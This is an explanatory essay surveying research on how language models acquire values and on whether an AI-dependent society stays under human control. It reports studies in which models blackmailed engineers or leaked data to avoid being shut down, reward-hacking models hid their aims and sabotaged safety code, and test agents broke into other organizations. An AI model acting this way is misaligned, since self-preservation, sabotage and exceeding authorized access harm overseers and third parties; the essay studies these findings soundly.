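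In one simple experiment, two copies of a model learned from the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on text that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on text that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were identical, so the earlier text must have determined which value each copy learned from them.

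The researchers then tested models as a company's email agent. The agent discovers that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a specification explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on text about the specification, then on examples of good behaviour, reduced harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training without that text, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent.

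However, the second model did about as well without the extra reading when it was given enough examples of that kind. The reading may reduce the number of examples a developer needs without teaching the model anything that examples could not.

Li and colleagues also compared specifications and found that models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harmful actions. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent when the rules came with more detailed sub-rules, and 2 per cent when they came with explanations. Moravec expected his robot companies to find creative interpretations of their laws, and explaining the purpose of a law seems to reduce such reinterpretation.

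### The machines that grade other machines

In post-training, companies usually train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores millions more. A reward model usually starts as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reward model keeps some of the language model's leanings.

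Researchers examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in base versions of Llama and Gemma.

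To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models on the same human choices. The gap narrowed, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 choices or more. A similar gap involving models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, remained even after that much training.

Pretraining can affect the finished assistant twice as a result. In the standard theory, post-training produces a model in which

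(probability of a reply) ∝ (base model's probability of that reply) × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how much the reward counts. If two replies earn the same reward, the assistant keeps the base model's odds between them. But the reward itself comes from a network with a pretraining history, so it may favour one of the replies for reasons that no human rater supplied. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness before anything else depended on the result. This study suggests that such a recognizer would already have leanings.

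The study mostly measures single-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" is weak evidence of how an assistant treats people. The study also doesn't identify what in the pretraining of Llama and Gemma caused the difference. Both preferences are recognizably human, so the finding supports the claim that models inherit values from text. It also shows that models can inherit different values without anyone choosing them.

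### Whose values models learn

In 2023 researchers began comparing models' answers with opinion surveys, which gave them a way to approach Hibbard's question "which of us?" In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put about 1,500 questions from American polls to nine models. The base models, which had learned only from text, gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Post-training on human feedback moved models' answers closer to those of liberal, wealthy and highly educated people.

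*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of people in 65 countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70.

Having developers in more countries does not seem to have fixed this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Haslett and colleagues that Chinese models tend to express American centre-left positions, except on censored topics. If so, a developer can impose its own line on the topics it cares about, while its model otherwise expresses much the same opinions as other models.

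Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made a much larger comparison, between 106 models and about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and placed the models' and people's answers on the same ten scales of values, such as power, tradition and concern for others. The people spread over a wide area, but the leading models clustered tightly at or beyond its edge. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on the researchers' measure, and most models were further than that from even their closest country.

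The models were closest to a type the researchers call the Dynamic Challenger. People of this type, about a tenth of those surveyed, rate stimulation, power and independence highly. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' values as idealized and attribute this to alignment training that makes models into stable, controllable tools.

Some of the contrast comes from the method. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country did, but a single person answering the same questions many times would probably vary less than a country too. The similarity between different models matters more, because Kurzweil wanted many makers so that the result would not depend on any one of them, yet their models give rather similar answers.

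A model could still have inherited an idealized set of values from humans. People often approve of more kindness and openness than they practise, so a model trained on approved answers might end up outside the range of actual people. Alternatively, it might have learned how a good person fills in a questionnaire. Researchers cannot tell from survey answers which explanation is right.

### Preferences nobody chose

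Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wanted to know whether a model's choices fit together well enough to count as a system of values. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for a score for each outcome that would explain the choices. In their formula,

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, no set of scores would fit. More capable models fitted the formula better, so their preferences were more consistent.

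No developer would have asked for some of those preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a life in Pakistan more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. The researchers also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If they are right, a model's values become more coherent as it becomes more capable, whether or not anybody intended those values. Repeated small steps would then give people a chance to correct the values only if someone looked for them.

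The method has drawn criticism. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that measures of models' cultural values change considerably with the format of the questions. Zhang and colleagues also found unstable answers on a subjective task, predicting which emoji belongs with a tweet. When asked each question five times, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of them, even at a setting meant to reduce randomness.

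A forced choice also gives a model no way to rate two lives as equal in a single answer. If it picked each life equally often, the formula would give both the same score, so forced choice alone doesn't explain a consistent preference. But the preference might be a weak association that affects the choice only when nothing else is at stake. The evidence for consistent preferences is stronger than the evidence for any particular exchange rate between lives, and neither shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medicine.

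### Whether values survive further training

The cheese experiment worked partly because the later examples didn't contradict what the models had read. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later examples do contradict it. The models had to choose among five ships for a trading run. Some had read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others had read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All then learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

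When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, the models with the charter background followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In another run, the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, to ones where the dispatcher put profit first, and the rate fell to 13 per cent.

In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter's rules about as often as before, so an examiner who only talked to it would have missed the change. In a related experiment using reinforcement learning, models sometimes quoted the charter in their written reasoning and then took the profitable option anyway. These experiments showed the distinction between knowing and caring from the argument between Barnett and Yudkowsky.

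The 2 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well and only the 164 favoured either one. When all the examples favoured the charter, models followed it even as following it became more expensive. A developer who gives plenty of clear examples may therefore be fairly safe on the matters those examples cover.

In one version of the experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Text about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. These partial gains are the more worrying result because nobody can demonstrate every situation a powerful system will meet. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

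Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested concern for animals, a value that companies rarely train for. Training on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with compassion raised one model's score on their test to 77 per cent, while a model trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs scored 40 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After ordinary training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals, both models scored about 52 per cent.

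A longer-lasting side effect was that a model trained only on text about animals also showed more compassion towards people than one trained on text about urban density. The difference remained after a round of ordinary training. Moravec speculated that machines might come to treat humans as people treat animals, so it would be useful if kindness to animals carried over to humans. The evidence comes from one small model, and the human part of the test had only 15 questions.

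Tice and colleagues' models behaved differently. Their post about the experiment, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that later training on harmless material undid some of the effects of post-training. The models drifted back towards their earlier behaviour, so those that had been trained on only positive accounts of AI became better behaved. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the different results, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. If early training has longer-lasting effects than late training, a developer who wants lasting values has to choose them before seeing how the finished model behaves.

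In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic reports early success in having AI agents improve a model's alignment, but says it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Further training can also change values it was not meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none.

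According to the persona selection model, code with hidden flaws suggests a malicious character, so training on it makes a malicious assistant more likely. Marks and colleagues mention a harmless parallel. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to say that the United States has 38 states, apparently because it had learned to talk like someone from the nineteenth century.

Anthropic found a similar effect in conditions closer to its own work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then had it practise on real training tasks where the cheats worked. Nobody rewarded any other misconduct, but once the model learned to cheat, it also began to hide its aims and cooperate with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code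 for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

Ordinary training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. A company that tested its model mostly in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed. Betley and colleagues had found that training on flawed code did not cause wider misconduct if the user had asked for such code, for a computer security class, for example. In Anthropic's experiment, telling the model that it could cheat reduced other misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model kept cheating.

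This safeguard works by changing what the cheating implies about the assistant's character, but it doesn't stop the cheating. Developers also have to suspect that they might be rewarding a cheat before they can permit it, and the trouble often starts with one that nobody has noticed.

### Why both sides cite these results

Emergent misalignment is encouraging in one way to advocates of alignment by default. A machine with alien goals could write flawed code and show no change elsewhere, but these models acquired a whole character of a kind familiar from human writing. Good traits may also come together, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. The improvement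 also withstood attempts to undermine it.

A critic will point out that 6,000 examples, all about code, were enough to bring out the bad character, a tiny amount compared with GPT-4o's pretraining. Documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent the effect either when Tice and colleagues tried them. *From Model Training to Model Raising*, by Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), calls values added after pretraining "lipstick on a pig". It proposes that developers rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single growing character, with good values from the first word. The proposal resembles Moravec's and Kurzweil's comparisons with bringing up a child, but no experiments support it yet.

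The bad character may also be the default in some situations. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, as did models from other companies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The company now thinks the behaviour came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training failed to suppress it. According to Anthropic's shorter account, nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When researchers ran a smaller version of that training, harmful behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

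This finding supports the claim that models learn behaviour from human text, where threatened characters often fight back, but it also undermines the hope that what they learn will be good enough.

It is also hard to predict which traits will come together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect on dozens of others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Patterns inside the models predicted it better (0.45). The paper also cites evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Training a model to value liberty and tolerance may therefore give it other traits that the descriptions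 of those values would not predict.

Different models arranged the values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them, so what developers learn about one model may carry over to the next. An advocate can take this as a sign that training on human text gives models a shared understanding of how human values relate to each other, but that understanding doesn't determine how a model will act.

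None of these experiments compares language models with an agent trained without human-made data, the comparison that Law said could refute his case for alignment by default.

In 2026, several agents exceeded their authority during real tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations. The same month, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In August, METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This looks more like excessive concern with scores than hostility to people, but the agents still broke into another company's computers.

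## Whether a society that depends on AI keeps it to human values, 2017 to 2026

The social half of the integration argument is that a civilization will keep its machines to human values because it builds, buys and lives with them. Experiments on individual models cannot settle this claim. Kurzweil has kept defending it, but his reasons had changed by 2024.

### Kurzweil's later versions

In 2017 an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Kurzweil how technologists could reduce the risks AI poses to human survival. He replied that no subroutine would keep AI benign because "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable" (transcript in Thompson, 2017, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*). His strategy, which he called "not fool-proof", was for people to practise the values they would like the future to have. He argued that this would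 help because intelligent machines would grow out of present civilization and enhance the people in it, rather than arrive like invaders from Mars.

This is the 2005 argument, except for what he says about the merger. In a longer transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he calls phones "brain extenders". He expects such devices to move inside the body, but considers being inside or outside it "an arbitrary distinction". If he is right, the merger has already begun without implants.

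Using a device does not give people control over its software, and by Kurzweil's reasoning, moving the device inside the body would not change that. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to expand their brains with layers of virtual neurons "in the cloud", on computers outside the body. Whoever runs those computers could change part of a person's thinking with a software update.

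Kurzweil was also oddly relaxed about politics in 2017. When Thompson suggested that American democracy had not been getting better, Kurzweil called the polarization unfortunate but said it did not really affect the issues he was discussing. He said that even the Second World War, "a pretty big blip", had left his trends untouched. The best known of those trends, the falling price of computing, could continue under a dictatorship. But his safeguard is a society that practises good values, which a dictatorship could destroy. He did say that a move toward totalitarianism would concern him more.

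The 2024 book's chapter "Peril" covers nuclear war, new biochemical threats, runaway nanotechnology and rogue AI, according to Honigmann's review in The Spectator. Time published an essay adapted from the book, *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024). In it, Kurzweil repeats that each step toward superintelligence needs market acceptance and that AI will reflect our values because "in an important sense it will *be* us". He still considers better governance and social institutions the most important safeguard. In 2005 he expected AI to be us because it would be in our bodies and brains, but in the essay he says that AI emerges from a deeply integrated economy and that we are "already a human-machine civilization".

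He also supports technical alignment, saying people should concentrate on making AI systems safe and aligned with human wellbeing instead of relying on an unstable distinction between humans and AI. He praises research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which looks for ways to make an AI report all the relevant information it has, not just what it predicts people want to hear. He argues that explanations alone won't be enough because even the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a program far above human level. He worries that an arms race could lead developers to neglect alignment.

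The essay does not repeat his earlier claims that intelligence is uncontrollable and that no purely technical strategy can work. His new timetable gives him good reason to drop them. In 2005 he expected people to have nanobots in their brains shortly before strong AI arrived. The 2024 book's jacket says that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, while the essay predicts brain–computer interfaces from the 2030s. With the order reversed, very capable machines would be entirely separate from people for some years, and people would need some other way to keep those machines safe.

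Kurzweil also came to describe the broad distribution of AI as a goal rather than a fact. In 2014 he took comfort from AI already being in a billion or two billion hands. In 2024 he said we should "work toward" a world where its powers are broadly distributed, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole.

He ends with nuclear weapons, which people have had the wisdom not to use since his childhood. That restraint is encouraging, but it disrupted daily life little, because businesses and hospitals don't depend on nuclear weapons. A society that had built AI into everything would find it much harder to stop using it.

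### The objection from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) grants most of Kurzweil's premises, assuming that AI improves gradually and that people adopt it because it is useful. It argues that humanity could still lose control of its future permanently, without any machine plotting against people.

They use coffee as an example. People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup because farmers, scientists, hauliers and baristas do the work, mostly out of self-interest. Businesses serve coffee drinkers because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century.

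Kulveit and colleagues call an economy, a state or a culture aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because it needs their work and thought to run. This second influence is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

AI could make companies less dependent on workers and governments less dependent on soldiers and police. A company that can replace its staff has less to fear from a strike. Soldiers and police may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. The argument holds even if the machines obey, and in the case of automated police the harm comes from their obedience.

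Culture has had a similar limit, because an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. But if AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea can persist without healthy human communities. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case bears on the hope that AI will inherit values from human writing, because machines will produce a growing share of the writing that future models learn from.

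Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice all this and object, those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that delegates to AI, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence may fall behind its rivals. Individuals will stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

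One outcome the paper describes, relative disempowerment, could be fairly comfortable, with people staying rich while machines make most of the economy's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford.

Much of the disagreement with Kurzweil comes from two meanings of "integration." AI can make workers more productive, or it can replace them. Kurzweil said in 2017 that AI would enhance people rather than displace them. If so, society will still need people, and their influence should last. But the same product can do either. A firm that buys a program to help its accountants may later find that it no longer needs the accountants, yet it will look just as integrated with AI as before.

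### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxes show how this might happen. Imagine a country that produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 are wages and 40 go to owners of businesses and property. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and other income at 15 per cent.

Firms then begin to replace workers with AI. The tax system may encourage them to do so, since employers pay payroll tax only on what they pay human employees, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

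Suppose that total income eventually doubles to 200 while wages fall to 20. With the same tax rates, the government's accounts would look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Other income, later mostly from automated production | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on other income | 6 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 33 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 18% |

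The government is richer but has less reason to invest in its workers. Suppose a training scheme costs 0.5 a year and raises wages by 5 per cent. Before automation, it adds 3 to wages and 0.9 to revenue, so it more than pays for itself. Afterwards, it adds 1 to wages and only 0.3 to revenue, so the treasury loses money on it.

Workers also lose bargaining power. If they all stopped work for a year before automation, the government would lose at least three quarters of its revenue, and probably more because most businesses would close. After automation, the same stoppage would cut revenue by less than a fifth if the machines kept running.

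The government could use its new wealth to support people who have lost their jobs. If it paid households 15 of its 33 units, they would receive slightly more from the state than the 14 they kept from their wages after tax. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of help would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state's goodwill, just as the state comes to depend less on them.

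The example assumes that automated production can be taxed without driving it away. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested this in a computer model. When AI suppliers cut back in response to the tax, steady-state output fell to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and revenue was roughly 5 to 25 per cent lower than if they had not cut back. But raising the rate still brought in more money throughout the range tested, so the government in that model could afford to stop relying on wages for revenue.

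It is less certain that the government would then neglect its citizens. The evidence is an analogy with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026) calls for a tax on the tokens that AI models process, to be passed before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The paper overstates its case by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on jobs and services for their citizens while giving them little say in government, so they illustrate relative disempowerment better than poverty.

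Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained democratic. It had working democratic institutions before the oil arrived, which suggests that the order matters. But Norway also still needed its people's work and taxed it. No country has yet tested whether democracy would survive if the government needed hardly any human labour.

### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so their protection against most kinds of disempowerment will be political. The political influence of pensioners supports this reply. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, yet politicians court them because they vote.

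Defenders of the disempowerment hypothesis can point to the British monarchy. Britain's tax collectors still work in the King's name, but he has no real say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Voters might similarly keep their formal powers while AI systems wrote the laws and advised politicians on which ones to pass. A weakness of the comparison is that English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his fate. People losing power to machines might also fight.

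Matthew Barnett, who had argued that GPT-4 was making progress on identifying human values, asked why a loss of power had to be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that hardly anyone considers this a tragedy. Kulveit and colleagues cite another writer who used the same example to show that owning property does not keep a group in power while the economy changes quickly.

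The landowners lost their dominance without starving, which supports Barnett, but their decline also suggests that holding shares in AI companies may not keep people in control. The people who displaced the landowners were also human, had much the same needs and lived under the same laws. Barnett's argument may be a good reason to accept a peaceful transfer of power, as Moravec did, but it doesn't show that human values would still direct events afterwards.

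*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical and guesses that some of these risks are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

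If AI systems were truthful and served their users, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organize. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that AI is aligned, which the integration argument was supposed to establish. People might also recognize the problem and still be unable to stop it. Every government might prefer a world in which people stayed in charge, yet each might automate its army because its neighbour was doing so. An AI can also serve an institution rather than the people in it. For example, a tax agency's AI that maximized revenue would serve the agency even if taxpayers objected.

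In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička argues that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the decline, so society slides toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He thinks people would react to what they expected AI to do, perhaps long before it did it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He calls such a break in social life, caused by the expectation of powerful AI, a "social singularity".

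Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But they may well underestimate it. Local opponents were already stopping American data centre projects in early 2026, when AI had replaced only a small part of human work. His criticism applies equally to Kurzweil, whose hundreds of benign steps also meet very little organized opposition. The prospect of resistance is not particularly reassuring, because it could be violent or aimed at the wrong targets.

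The disempowerment hypothesis remains speculative. It assumes that AI will replace people in nearly all work, including new kinds of work not yet imagined. It also assumes that competition usually defeats coordination, although governments have restricted child labour and chemical weapons. Kulveit and colleagues infer how a state would treat people it did not need from the behaviour of states that need them less, and they concede that there is little outside evidence of how well societies are aligned. Still, their argument seriously weakens Kurzweil's. He treats AI's integration into the economy as a reason to expect it to serve people, but the economy has served people partly because it needed them.

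### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion close to Kurzweil's with a much less dramatic argument. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes the invention of new methods from the development of products, and both from the adoption of those products and the slow changes organizations make to use them well. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades too, however quickly the models improve.

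They also reject the picture of a superintelligence facing unaided humans. People have always extended their abilities with tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people using AI. Kurzweil says something similar about brain extenders, but he predicts that the machine part of our thinking will soon dwarf the rest. They expect people to remain in control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that the systems do it.

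Their view doesn't require machines to have human values. A bank can employ a dishonest cashier fairly safely if it counts the money every evening, and good controls could make it similarly safe to use an AI with odd preferences. This avoids many of the difficulties with inherited values, as long as people can still check the AI's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will usually be bad for business, and that regulators can deal with many of the exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues predict nearly the opposite, that careful firms will lose to reckless ones. The history of self-driving cars supports the first prediction. Cruise lost its Californian permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later stopped funding the service, while its more cautious rival Waymo expanded. But an injury to a pedestrian is easy to notice and to blame on somebody.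 If a thousand firms each delegate a few more decisions to AI every year, there may never be an accident for a regulator to investigate.

### Many minds and designed markets

Kurzweil's idea that AI will come from many makers and merge with society has recent defenders who put less weight on implants. In "Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion" (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always been plural and social. They say humans became so capable by talking, trading and building institutions, and they expect superintelligence to resemble a growing city more than a single giant brain. They see a kind of society even inside individual models, because they think reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems partly by simulating an argument between different points of view.

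They conclude that training one model to please one user is too narrow an approach to alignment. They want institutions for mixed groups of people and AI systems, with roles, rules, and checks and balances like those of courts and markets. Their proposal makes Kurzweil's advice to improve social institutions more concrete, because the institutions would govern the machines directly. But a system can have many participants and elaborate rules and still be bad for the people in it, as slave markets were.

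Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept a similar picture but are more worried by it. "Distributional AGI Safety" (2025) considers "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that first appears in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, and a third write an analysis that none of them could have produced on its own. Testing each agent separately would miss what the group could do, including any harm that arose only from the agents' interaction.

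Tomašev and colleagues do not expect a market of such agents to stay safe by itself. They propose running agent economies inside sandboxes, environments partly or wholly cut off from the ordinary economy, with records that auditors can check, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. Moravec wanted anti-trust rules for his robot companies for much the same reason. They accept Kurzweil's premise that AI will come from many sources and work through markets, but they treat good behaviour as something people have to design. Someone would also have to enforce the rules, and if a state did so, it would face the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

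### Observations that would tell the views apart

The views overlap, and most include a call for better institutions. They differ on what would keep AI serving human purposes, so different observations would count against each.

| View | What holds AI to human purposes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Market acceptance, good institutions and eventually the merger | People accept AI mainly because they cannot afford to refuse it |
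| Kulveit and colleagues | Society's need for human work and consent, which AI can remove | People keep their influence long after society stops needing their work |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow adoption and human control | Organizations drop human control and do better as a result |
| Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas | Institutions shared by people and AI | Such institutions work smoothly while people lose their say in them |
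| Tomašev and colleagues | Designed rules for markets of agents | Large agent markets stay safe without special rules |

Some early evidence comes from the AI companies, which delegate more to AI than most organizations do. At Anthropic, Claude was leading part of the research by August 2026, but people still supervised it, and human review had become a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as support for their prediction that people would move into controlling AI as it did more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competitive firms try to remove bottlenecks. Whether companies keep their human reviewers will be better evidence than Claude's share of the work. If they keep them even when rivals drop theirs and move faster, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right.

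The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view, because OpenAI was running the test but another company suffered the intrusion. The theory that poor control is bad for business is weaker when someone else is harmed, unless courts or regulators make the responsible company pay. The case also supports Tomašev and colleagues' interest in groups of agents, although it happened in a test and provides little evidence of how agents would behave in a market.

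Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. Increases would show that people were delegating more, but not necessarily that they were losing influence, since a company's owner can delegate nearly everything to managers and still dismiss them.

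A better test would be a conflict between what voters want and what brings the government revenue. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from automated production, and voters want a law that would noticeably reduce that revenue, such as one reserving land or electricity for households. If the law passes and the government enforces it, people still have influence that does not come from their work. If such laws regularly fail despite support from large majorities, Kulveit and colleagues have a strong case. Nobody can run this test until a government depends on AI for its income, and by then voters may have lost much of the leverage they would need to change course.
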